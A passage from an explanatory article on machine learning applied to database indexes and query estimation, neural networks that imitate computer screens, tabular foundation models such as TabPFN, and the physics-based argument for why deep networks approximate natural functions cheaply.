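Databases can also use predictions. To find a customer's record without reading the whole table, a database uses an index, usually a B-tree, which is a branching structure where each comparison narrows down where the record can be. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of model, since it takes a key, such as a customer number, and returns a position in a sorted list. They proposed replacing it with a learned model.

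If a table has N records and F(k) is the fraction of keys no greater than k, the record with key k is at position

N × F(k).

If customer numbers run from 1,001 to 1,001,000 without gaps, the formula is k − 1,000, and one subtraction replaces the tree. Real keys are less regular, and a single model of F is usually too inaccurate. *ALEX* (2019), which develops the idea further, explains that the original design therefore used a hierarchy of models. The top model chooses among more specialised models, and one at the bottom predicts the position.

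The prediction can be inexact because the database can search the records around it. If the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, an ordinary search of the 201 places in that range always finds the right record and takes at most eight comparisons, compared with 20 for a search of a million records.

This is an unusually easy learning problem. F has only one input, so there is no curse of dimensionality, and every key in the table is available for training. As long as the table stays the same, the model never has to predict the position of a record it hasn't seen. Kraska and colleagues reported lookups up to 70% faster than with well-optimised B-trees, using about a tenth of the memory. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) confirmed on four real datasets that learned indexes can beat conventional ones when the data are read-only and held in memory in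 one dense list. Kraska co-wrote that paper, so the test was not independent.

Changes to the data are harder to handle. Adding a record near the start of the list moves every later record by one place, so the model's predictions for all of them are out of date. The original learned index did not support insertions, updates or deletions. *ALEX* addresses this by storing the records differently.

### Estimating the size of a query's result

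Before a database answers a complicated question, a component called the query optimiser chooses the order of the steps, based on estimates of how many records each step will produce. If the estimate is that ten cars will match a search, the database may look up their owners one by one, but for ten million cars it is quicker to read the whole list of owners once. A bad estimate can make a query run orders of magnitude more slowly, although the answer will still be right.

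A simple way to estimate how many rows match a query is to assume that columns are independent. Suppose that 1% of a million cars are Ferraris and 10% are red. The database estimates that there are 1,000 red Ferraris. If half of all Ferraris are red, the true number is 5,000. Researchers measure the error by the q-error, which is the larger of the estimate and the true number divided by the smaller. Here it is 5.

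Some learned estimators train on past queries and their results. Others train on the table itself and learn how its columns depend on each other. One of these, Naru, breaks the probability of a combination into steps:

P(make, colour) = P(make) × P(colour | make).

For the Ferraris this gives 0.01 × 0.5, which is correct.

In *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2020) asked whether such models were good enough for real databases. They compared five learned methods, none of which they had developed, with nine traditional ones on tables of 49,000 to 11.6 million rows. The learned methods were more accurate as long as the data did not change, but only one was about as fast as existing database systems. The others typically took 10 to 1,000 times as long to train and to produce estimates.

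When the data changed quickly, the learned methods could not keep up and often made large errors, partly because the database must answer queries with the old model until retraining finishes. Shortening the retraining reduces this delay but can make the new model less accurate. The learned methods did better when the data changed more slowly, but none was clearly the best.

How well an estimator handles new data depends on how it learns. In a test reported in *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021), researchers trained models on the half of a dataset created before 2014 and then added the rest. The paper concludes that estimators trained on past queries are impractical for changing databases, because new records make the old results wrong. Among estimators trained on the table itself, those that could adjust easily did better. BayesCard kept its structure and updated only its parameters,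 and queries ran as fast after the change as before. Two others had structures that fitted the old data too closely to work well after the update.

A later design, *ALECE* (2023), predicts the size of a result from both the query and the current state of the database. It is meant to stay accurate between updates by learning how changes in the data affect the answer. As with Borg, the improvement comes from giving the network more of the system's state.

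These problems still limited practical use in October 2026. Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) write in *SWatcher+* that deploying learned estimators in changing databases "remains challenging", and that a popular practice is to retrain them at regular intervals. They connected their models to PostgreSQL, a widely used database, from outside its optimiser. They describe this arrangement as typical of research, which suggests that learned estimators were not yet a standard part of such databases.

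Even careful monitoring can take more time than it saves. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a system that tracked the true sizes of many results and retrained when errors grew saved 66 seconds of query time but added 116 seconds of work. They then built a more selective system that watches only the estimates whose errors would lead to a poor plan, and corrects them without waiting for retraining. With one learned model, queries and upkeep together took 44% to 101% as long as with regular retraining, and the new system was faster on 14 of 16 query types. Much of the gain came from ordinary bookkeeping. For example, when someone adds a matching record, the system adds one to a stored count, which keeps the count exact without any learning.

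### Drawing a computer's screen

Replacing a computer system is a different task, because no conventional program remains to correct the network's mistakes. The most ambitious attempt so far is *Neural Computers*, by Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta and KAUST, a Saudi university. They want a single network to do the work of a computer's processor, memory and display. Their prototypes are video models that predict the next picture on the screen. At each step,

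hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ), and the network draws xₜ₊₁ from G(hₜ).

Here xₜ is the current picture, uₜ is the user's input and hₜ is a long list of numbers that has to serve as the computer's memory. F updates this memory and G turns it into a picture. If the user creates a file, the only record of it is in h.

The researchers began with a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands. One version of the network learned from about 1,100 hours of public recordings, cut into 824,000 clips of roughly five seconds. Another learned from about 128,000 cleaner recordings, which they made with scripts. Both started from Wan2.1, an existing video model that produced garbled text when asked for a terminal. After training, the screens were readable, with plausible colours, prompts and scrolling.

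The text the network produced was often readable but wrong. On the scripted recordings, 54% of characters and 31% of complete lines matched the real screen. The output also depended heavily on the prompt. For the public recordings, the network's images were closest to the real ones when the prompt described the screen in detail, including the exact words on it. In these tests the network continued recorded sessions, and nobody used it as a live computer.

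Zhuge and colleagues tested whether the scripted version could calculate by giving it 100 arithmetic problems in the terminal. It got 4% right, while Google's video model Veo 3.1 got 2% and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%. When the researchers rewrote the prompts, their network's score rose to 83% without any change to its parameters.

The new prompts gave more detail about what the screen should show. Zhuge and colleagues warn that such prompts can contain strong hints, or even the result of a calculation already done by a separate text system. The network was well prepared to use a supplied answer, because about half of the captions in its arithmetic training data had included the correct one. If a prompt says that the terminal will display 1,776 after the user types 37 × 48, the network only has to draw four digits. The researchers therefore treat the 83% as evidence that the network follows instructions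 and draws text faithfully, and do not claim that it does arithmetic. They suggest that Sora 2's high score might have a similar explanation.

### A desktop that forgets folders

Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a network, *NeuralOS*, to imitate a small Linux desktop with windows, a mouse and four applications. It learned from 122,000 recordings of 30 seconds each, or about 1,000 hours. Training and data processing took 23,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The finished system produces 18 pictures per second on one graphics processor, fast enough for live use.

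People who saw clips of the network's output, up to 20 seconds long, beside recordings of the real desktop were only slightly better than chance at telling which was real. The cursor appeared within two pixels of the right place on each axis because the researchers gave the network a map of the cursor's position. An earlier version without the map was off by about 100 pixels.

The network was much worse at predicting what should happen next. Rivard and colleagues selected moments when the screen changed substantially, such as when a window opened, and sorted the changes into 73 types. The network produced the right type 37.7% of the time. Always choosing the most common type would have been right 1.4% of the time, so the network had learned a good deal. Some of its errors were only differences in timing. It also handled typing poorly.

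A test of memory shows the problem more directly. The researchers created a folder, closed the window and reopened it 256 pictures later, after about 17 seconds. The network still showed the folder 62% of the time. When they had not created one, it correctly showed no folder 98% of the time. These results are impressive given that the window reopened after only eight pictures during training, but an operating system that loses more than a third of new folders is useless.

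The two projects also differ on which recordings train a network best. Zhuge and colleagues, who built a desktop version too, found that 110 hours of purposeful work by an AI agent gave better pictures than either 1,000 hours of slow random activity or 400 hours of fast random activity. But when Rivard and colleagues used only an agent's recordings, their network learned that a window closes whenever the cursor moves towards its close button, because the agent had nearly always gone on to click. Random movements supplied the missing cases, in which the cursor moved towards the button without a click. Both findings can be true, since picture-similarity scores may not reveal a false rule of this kind.

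Rivard and colleagues also trained the network to simulate opening and playing the game *Doom*, which they had never installed on the desktop. They did this by editing recordings of the game into recordings of the desktop. The same method could be useful for trying out new interfaces. The result also shows that the network learns whatever sequences of images are in its training data, whether or not a working program produced them.

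### How small errors add up

One wrong step can spoil a computer's whole calculation, just as one wrong token can break a program. If a network gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
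|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | about 0 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.005% |
| 99.99999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90.5% |

A simulated desktop running at 15 frames per second goes through 1,000 steps in just over a minute. With an error rate of one in three billion instructions, a processor that carries out three billion instructions per second would have only a 37% chance of getting through one second without a mistake.

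Real processors do far better than this, although their electrical signals are always slightly noisy. Each circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and outputs a fresh signal near the middle of the right range. Small disturbances therefore disappear at every step instead of building up. The memory h in a neural computer is a list of continuous numbers, and nothing in the basic design corrects small errors in them. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that future versions will need discrete operations and verifiable calculations, which would make them more like conventional computers.

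Errors are not always independent, because one can lead to more. This happened in early versions of *NeuralOS*. The network was trained only on real pictures of the screen, but when it ran, it had to continue from its own slightly faulty pictures, and the screen quickly deteriorated. Rivard and colleagues reduced the problem by sometimes replacing a real picture with a generated one during training, so that the network learned to handle its own mistakes.

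Checking can also keep errors from accumulating. If 0.1% of steps are wrong, but a test catches 99% of those errors and the system then redoes the step correctly, only one step in 100,000 remains wrong. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises from 37% to 99%. This is one reason coding agents do much better when they can run their programs.

Borg's average efficiency is much less sensitive to small errors than an exact calculation is. In a cell of 1,239 machines, as in one of Akhauri and colleagues' examples, a machine that does 10% less work than expected lowers the average by about 0.008%. Misjudging a few machines therefore hardly matters. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as a new type of processor that slows every job, don't. In an exact calculation, a tiny difference in the input can change the whole output. For example,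 adding 1 to 9,998 gives 9,999, which changes only the last digit, while adding 1 to 9,999 gives 10,000.

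## Why did neural networks long lose to decision trees on tables of records?

The Borg surrogate read long written descriptions, but most organisations keep their records in tables. Until recently, neural networks were seldom the best way to make predictions from a table. Decision trees dominated this work for about 20 years, as Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*.

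Researchers call records arranged in rows and columns tabular data. In a car dealer's table, each row is a car, and the columns might give its age, mileage, colour and price. The task is to predict one column, the target, from the others. People decided what each column records and in which units, but the order of the columns means nothing, so swapping age and colour loses no information. The order of pixels in a photograph does matter, and shuffling them destroys the picture. Designers of image networks can therefore build in the knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together, but a table has no such pattern for them to use.

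Tables also have little in common with each other. A word means much the same in one document as in another, but the number 7 may be an age in one table and an acidity level in the next. Most tables are small, too. Hollmann and colleagues found that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public collection, had fewer than 10,000 rows.

### How boosted trees predict

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether a car is more than five years old. Its prediction is the average price of the training cars with the same answers. Boosting adds up many small trees. The training program fits each new tree, hₘ, to the errors that remain, and adds a fraction η of its output to the running prediction:

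Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x).

Suppose cars sell for £10,000 on average, newer ones for £4,000 more and older ones for £2,000 less. With η = 0.1, the first tree moves the predictions to £10,400 and £9,800, and the second is fitted to the remaining errors. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular programs that work this way. Each question in a tree only compares a value with a threshold, so switching the mileage column from miles to kilometres doesn't affect the predictions.

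### The 2022 comparison

New neural networks for tables often seemed to beat trees in the papers that introduced them, then did worse on other data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux set up a fairer test in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). They collected 45 tables from various fields, nearly all with at least 3,000 rows, and cut the larger training sets to 10,000 rows. They compared three tree methods with four networks, two of them transformers designed for tables.

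Every method has settings that the user must choose, such as the number of trees or layers. The researchers tried about 400 random combinations for each table, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured its accuracy on test data. The searches took 20,000 hours of computing.

Trees were ahead at every stage of the search, and each attempt with them was usually faster. The performance gap was wider on tables with categories, such as colour, but most of it remained on purely numerical tables.

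The researchers left out tables, such as those on poker and chess, whose target column is an exact function of the others. Their result therefore applies to noisy records of the world and provides little evidence about how well models learn rules that people designed.

### Three causes

To find out why trees did better, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and measured which methods lost accuracy. They limited these experiments to numerical columns and targets with two possible values.

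One suspected cause was that the target functions are irregular. A car's price might drop sharply when its warranty ends, for example. The researchers blurred such details in the training data by replacing each target value yᵢ with a weighted average of the values in similar rows,

ỹᵢ = Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the weight K shrinks as the rows become less alike. They left the test data alone. A little blurring clearly reduced the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not learned the fine detail in the first place. A large enough network can represent a sharp drop very closely, so approximation error is an unlikely explanation. Gradient descent tends to find smooth functions, whereas a tree can reproduce the drop with a single question.

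Uninformative columns were another possible cause. The researchers ranked the columns by importance and found that boosted trees lost little accuracy without the less important half. Removing those columns narrowed the gap between trees and the plainer networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. A tree can ignore a useless column by never testing it, but a network starts with random weights on every column and has to learn from the data which columns to discount.

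The remaining cause is that each column has a meaning of its own. Let a be a car's age and k its mileage, both rescaled to comparable units. Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives two new columns,

u = (a + k)/√2 and v = (a − k)/√2.

The rotation loses no information, but it turns the question "is a greater than c?" into "is u + v greater than c√2?". A tree that looks at one column at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase of many questions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of all the columns, so a plain network can learn the rotated table as easily as the original.

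Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated the data in their tables, which replaced the original columns with mixtures of them. One of the plain networks kept its accuracy while the other methods got worse, and the networks overtook the trees. The trees had done well because their inductive bias suited the original columns. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learner is best for every function.

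Rotation also helps to explain why uninformative columns hurt neural networks. The paper cites a proof by Andrew Ng that, for any learner unaffected by rotation, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a learner has to work out from the examples which directions matter, even though the table's columns are a strong hint. This is a serious handicap with only 10,000 rows. The experiments do not show how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

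### A network trained on artificial tables

Hollmann and colleagues found a way to give a network a better inductive bias without specifying it by hand. Their network, TabPFN, is a transformer that learned from about 100 million artificial tables. A program generated each one as follows:

1. It chose the size of the table and drew a random diagram of causes and effects.
2. It gave each effect a random formula, such as a small neural network, a sine wave, a sudden step or a decision tree.
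3. For every row, it fed random numbers into the diagram and calculated the effects, adding noise along the way.
4. It picked some points of the diagram as columns and another as the target, then added complications such as missing values.

Some diagrams had separate parts, so a column from one part could be irrelevant to a target in another. The artificial tables therefore contained two of the difficulties Grinsztajn and colleagues had identified: irregular functions and useless columns.

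During training, the program hid the target in some rows of each table, and the network learned to predict it from the rest of the table. On a real table, TabPFN takes in the complete rows and the rows whose target is unknown, then predicts the missing targets in one pass, without changing its parameters. It has learned a general method for tables instead of learning each table separately, as other networks do.

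In theory, the method approximates Bayesian prediction. Let D be the complete rows of a new table, and let k stand for one of the ways in which the generator can produce a table. The ideal prediction of a target y from the other columns x is

p(y | x, D) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) p(k | D), where p(k | D) ∝ p(D | k) p(k).

Suppose the generator produces steps and straight lines equally often, and the new rows are nine times as probable under steps as under lines. Steps then get 90% of the weight and lines get 10%. If steps imply a price of £5,000 for a certain car and lines imply £7,000, the ideal prediction is the weighted average, £5,200.

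Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each table so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. Where the target was a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 without tuning, and CatBoost averaged 0.822 after tuning. Where the target was a number, they averaged 0.923 and 0.875. This scaling can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN won on most tables. It also beat the trees on the tables from the 2022 comparison.

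TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories, while the other methods had up to four hours for tuning. The 2.8 seconds exclude its original training, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors, but users don't have to repeat it for each new table.

Two further tests suggest that the gain came from a better inductive bias. TabPFN did as well with half of the training rows as the next best method did with all of them. Adding useless columns hardly affected TabPFN but hurt an ordinary network. However, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make a single prediction from a table of 10,000 rows and ten columns, a thousand times as long as CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues also expected trees to do better on larger tables and on very irregular numerical targets.

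### Where things stood in late 2026

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network trained once and then applied to many tables. Prior Labs, which two of TabPFN's developers helped found, has steadily raised the limit on table size. According to the company's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the September 2026 version handles a million rows and 6,000 columns.

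The usual test is TabArena, for which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 tables from 1,053. It rates methods by Elo, a system borrowed from chess. If two methods have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that the first does better on a given task is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 400 points thus corresponds to odds of ten to one. These are some of the results that Prior Labs reported in September, with times in seconds per 1,000 rows:

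| Method | Elo | Training | Prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabFM, from Google | 1,780 | 17.1 | 7.00 |
| RealMLP, an ordinary network, tuned | 1,474 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, standard settings | 1,355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| RealMLP, standard settings | 1,217 | 10.1 | 1.69 |

By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned LightGBM on about 93% of tasks. RealMLP's rating shows that a network can also overtake boosted trees without artificial tables, but only after a lot of tuning. With standard settings, RealMLP is well behind CatBoost.

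Some of TabArena's maintainers are affiliated with Prior Labs, so results from elsewhere are a useful check. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, used TabFM to predict changes in companies' earnings. TabFM was more accurate than several tree methods and a fine-tuned language model, although some of the tree methods were faster.

Results are less one-sided on harder tables. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) assembled 142 tables, some with up to a million training rows. In some tests, the new rows came from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as another hospital. A foundation model was clearly best on 50% of the tables and tied with the best conventional method on another 20%. Trees or ordinary networks won on the remaining 42.

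A statistical analysis linked the foundation models' weaker results to datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and to datasets whose test rows came from unfamiliar groups. The comparison allowed time to tune the conventional methods but did not fine-tune the foundation models. However, several of the researchers had helped develop the foundation models tested, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the models' weaknesses.

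TabPFN-3.5 has since ranked first overall on this benchmark. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods at predicting for unfamiliar groups and later periods. When larger tables are included, tuned ordinary networks still do better than both TabPFN-3.5 and trees in these two cases.

The main remaining advantages of trees are their speed and low computing needs. In the table above, CatBoost with standard settings predicts about 20 times as fast as TabPFN-3.5. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) reports a similar trade-off from a test of 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models were the most accurate family, but trees and tuned ordinary networks often did better when computing time was limited. A bank that must approve card payments within milliseconds may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate tree.

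### What artificial tables can and cannot replace

TabPFN's success shows that a suitable inductive bias can make up for a shortage of real examples, and that a network can learn one from artificial data. Reading examples with a transformer is not enough by itself. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Czarnecki (2026) gave a leading language model whole tables and asked for predictions in a single pass, without tools. Of the nine methods tested on 31 datasets, the language model was the only one whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. A language model with tools could run CatBoost or TabPFN instead.

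The approach depends on artificial tables that resemble real ones. In the Bayesian formula, if the generator never produces a certain kind of table, p(k) is zero for that kind, and no number of real rows can raise its weight above zero. A trained network only approximates the formula, so it may cope somewhat better with such tables, but developers still gain from widening the range of artificial tables. Amazon's model ranked first among single models on TabArena in November, which *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) attributes to a broader mix of artificial tables.

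Prior Labs likewise changed its generator for TabPFN-3.5 to produce more tables with unfamiliar groups, many columns or many categories, and the network improved on real tables of all three kinds. The generator changes may not explain all of the improvement, because the company also made the network about four times as large and, in some tests, gave it each row's group. Training on real data can also help. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports better results after fine-tuning on real tables.

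Some tables come from software with strict rules, and there neither kind of data may be enough. A shop's database might require the total of every order to equal the sum of its items. Klein and Hoffart, in *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*, built pairs of databases in which one obeyed such rules and the other broke them, while the values in single columns and pairs of columns followed almost the same distributions. If the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, a classifier that has only those distributions to go on must be wrong at least

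(1 − TV)/2

of the time. With TV at 0.02, that is 49%. XGBoost, TabPFN and a similar network were right 50.1% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Information about how the records were linked closed most of the gap, but the classifiers still missed errors in values that the software derives from other values. Klein and Hoffart conclude that a model needs access to the rules themselves.

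## Why are functions that come from physics simple to approximate?

TabPFN could learn from artificial tables because real tables resemble them. Networks that predict airflow or recognise photographs must also benefit from some regularity in the functions they learn.

A yes-or-no function of n bits gives one answer for each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, so writing down an arbitrary function of this kind takes 2ⁿ bits. That is eight bits for a function of three bits, but about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ bits for a function of a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet networks with a few million parameters can classify photographs with many more pixels than this picture.

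Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that the functions people care about belong to a tiny and exceptionally simple minority, largely because of the laws of physics. They use "cheap" to mean learning with few parameters.

### Turning classification into an energy

Suppose a machine must tell two types of washer apart by their thickness, x. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a washer is of type y:

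p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over all types y′. Now write H_y(x) for −ln p(x | y) and μ_y for −ln p(y). The same formula becomes

p(y | x) = e^(−H_y(x) − μ_y) / Σ e^(−H_y′(x) − μ_y′).

Similarly, when a physical system is at a fixed temperature, each state with energy H has a probability proportional to e^(−H), in suitable units. Lin and colleagues therefore call H_y a Hamiltonian, the physics term for the function that gives a system's energy.

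The operation on the right is softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by their sum. Most classification networks end with softmax, so the rest of the network only has to compute H for each type and add the constants μ.

For the washers, H is simple. Suppose type A averages 2.0 mm and type B 2.2 mm, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. Apart from a shared constant, H_A is (x − 2.0)²/0.02 and H_B is (x − 2.2)²/0.02. A washer of 2.05 mm has energies of 0.125 for type A and 1.125 for type B. If both types are equally common, softmax gives a 73% probability of type A. If only one washer in ten is type A, μ changes and the probability falls to 23%.

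### Multiplying with four neurons

Both energies are polynomials, which consist of sums and products. Every neuron computes a weighted sum, so a network that needs few neurons to multiply also needs few to compute a short polynomial.

Let s be the function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum, and suppose that it is smooth, with a second derivative s″(0) that is not zero. Then

[s(u+v) + s(−u−v) − s(u−v) − s(−u+v)] / (4s″(0)) ≈ uv.

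Expanding s(z) as s(0) + s′(0)z + ½s″(0)z² and so on shows why. The constants cancel because two terms have a plus sign and two have a minus sign. The odd powers cancel because u + v and u − v each appear once as is and once negated. The squares leave s″(0)[(u+v)² − (u−v)²], which equals 4s″(0)uv.

With the exponential function as s, u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the four values are 1.34986, 0.74082, 0.90484 and 1.10517. The formula gives 0.02017, while the true product is 0.02, so the error is about 0.8%. Multiplying both inputs by a small number λ and dividing the result by λ² reduces the error. With λ = 0.1 it falls to about 0.008%, and the network still has four neurons.

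A network of fixed size can therefore approximate a given polynomial as closely as desired, if its parameters are precise enough. The universal approximation theorem is weaker, since it lets the network grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks. If s″(0) is zero, adding a constant to each neuron's input shifts it to a point where s″ is nonzero. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) notes that the result fails for ReLU networks, because they approximate a curve with flat pieces, and following the curve more closely always takes more pieces.

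### How physics shortens the polynomial

A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d)!/(n!d!) coefficients, which can still be far too many. Lin and colleagues point to three properties of physical systems that reduce the number.

The first is low order, meaning that the Hamiltonians in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. The Hamiltonian of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4. One reason is that a low-order polynomial approximates any smooth function well near a point, and physicists often study small disturbances. Another is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve. The energy of a bell curve is quadratic, as in the washer example.

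Locality means things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, so most of the possible products of variables have a coefficient of zero. Symmetry means the same law holds in different places or at different times, so many of the remaining coefficients are equal.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a microphone that records the air pressure at n successive moments. For 1,000 readings, the counts are:

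| Assumption | Numbers needed |
|---|---:|
| None, with 256 possible levels per reading | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ |
| H is a polynomial of degree 4 | 42 billion |
| H is a polynomial of degree 2 | 501,501 |
| Also, only neighbouring readings interact | 3,000 |
| Also, the same law holds at every moment | 3 |

The 3,000 coefficients are one constant, 1,000 for the readings, 1,000 for their squares and 999 for the products of neighbouring readings. Symmetry reduces each kind to a single coefficient, and the constant can be calculated from the others because probabilities must add up to 1. Symmetry can also reduce the number of training examples a learner needs.

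### Data made in simple steps

Three numbers can describe a steady hiss, but not speech or music. Lin and colleagues explain richer data as the outcome of several simple steps, each depending only on the result of the one before.

The main example is the Planck satellite, which measured radiation left over from the early universe. About ten cosmological parameters, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of density fluctuations (about 10⁴ numbers). These statistics determine the pattern of radiation on the sky (10⁸ numbers). Radio noise from our galaxy mixes with this radiation to give maps at several frequencies (10⁹ numbers), and the telescope turns those maps into 10¹² measurements.

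Astronomers want to work backwards from the measurements to the parameters. The paper proves that they can undo the steps one at a time without losing any relevant information. At each step they need to keep only a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. For instance, an engineer who uses 1,000 parts to estimate how often a machine makes faulty ones needs only the number of faulty parts, not their order. The calculation is then a chain of functions, f₀(f₁(f₂(f₃(x)))), and a deep network can use a few layers for each function.

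Condensing the data early also saves a lot of computing. The last step of the Planck analysis takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that means 10¹² operations for the 10⁴ numbers that describe the fluctuations, but 10³⁶ for the raw measurements.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the part about multiplication. Lin and colleagues say only that a small network can plausibly carry out each step. They also note that the 32 parameters of the standard model define the probability of every possible image of a galaxy. But a probability that can be described briefly may still take a long calculation, and nobody can compute a picture of a galaxy directly from particle physics.

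### What depth saves

A single hidden layer, meaning one row of neurons between the inputs and the output, could do the same work if it were big enough. "No-flattening theorems", as Lin and colleagues call them, show how much bigger it would have to be.

Their main theorem concerns the product of n numbers. A deep network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes n − 1 gates of four neurons each. A network with one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons.

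| Numbers to multiply | Hidden layers when multiplying in pairs | Neurons | Neurons with one hidden layer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 28 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 60 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 5 | 124 | 4,294,967,296 |

The network with one hidden layer has one neuron for each way of assigning plus and minus signs to the inputs. It adds each neuron's output if the number of minus signs is even and subtracts it if the number is odd. Every unwanted term up to degree n then cancels, as in the four-neuron gate, which is the case n = 2.

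A simplified version of Rolnick and Tegmark's proof shows why a much smaller layer would not be enough. Differentiating the product of 32 inputs with respect to any 16 of them leaves the product of the other 16. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose the 16, and none of the resulting products is a weighted sum of the others. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron j contributes a term of the form wⱼ(aⱼ·x)³² to the degree-32 part of the output. Differentiating this term with respect to any 16 inputs gives a multiple of (aⱼ·x)¹⁶. With m neurons, every derivative is therefore a weighted sum of the same m functions, so matching all 601,080,390 products requires at least 601,080,390 neurons. The full proof uses derivatives of every order and raises the minimum to 2³².

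Depth doesn't always help with small problems. Rolnick and Tegmark prove that a product of powers, x₁^r₁ · x₂^r₂ and so on, takes (r₁+1)(r₂+1)… neurons in one hidden layer. The factor FL³ in the steel beam formula therefore takes 2 × 4 = 8 neurons, while multiplying F, L, L and L in pairs would take 12.

Large problems also don't require great depth. A network with two hidden layers can multiply 32 inputs by splitting them into eight groups of four. It uses 16 neurons to multiply each group and 256 to multiply the eight results, for a total of 384, while a network with one hidden layer would need more than four billion. Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no network with the same number of hidden layers can do much better than this kind of grouping. They also trained networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2. As they had predicted, the size needed for a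 low error fell rapidly with depth, so gradient descent can find at least rough solutions to this problem.

Flattening a network can require many more connections, even when the network only computes weighted sums. For a signal of n readings, the Fourier transform, which splits the signal into its frequencies, takes n² connections in one layer because every output depends on every input. The fast Fourier transform reuses intermediate sums and takes about 2n log₂ n connections. For 1,024 readings, that is 20,480 connections instead of 1,048,576.

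### A dispute about renormalisation

The first published criticism was about a side issue, renormalisation. Physicists use this method to describe a material at larger and larger scales. For example, they might replace each block of atoms in a magnet with a single average atom and work out how the magnet's Hamiltonian changes. In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab had argued that certain deep networks that learn from unlabelled data carry out a form of renormalisation.

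An early version of Lin and Tegmark's paper rejected this and gave as a counterexample a transformation that preserved a system's free energy (a single number calculated from all its possible states) but changed the probabilities of those states. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that their argument relied on a stricter condition, which the counterexample violated. They suggested that a typo in their own paper might have contributed to the misunderstanding, and did not comment on Lin and Tegmark's other claims about neural networks.

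Lin and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that even the stricter condition is too weak. Any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, so either could count as a renormalised version of the other. They added that physicists choose which large-scale features matter, such as the average magnetisation, whereas unlabelled data come with no such choice.

A later experiment gave each side some support. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) trained networks on a simple model of a magnet. The networks grouped the atoms into blocks, much as renormalisation does, but their weights did not match the calculated ones. The results on multiplication and depth don't depend on which side is right.

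### When the simplicity disappears

More important in practice, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the Hamiltonian of a simple system can become complicated if the data omit some variables or contain complicated functions of the original ones.

The washers show how this happens. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of both types, and nobody has recorded which is which. Apart from a constant, the energy for the whole batch is

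H(x) = −ln[½e^(−(x−2.0)²/0.02) + ½e^(−(x−2.2)²/0.02)].

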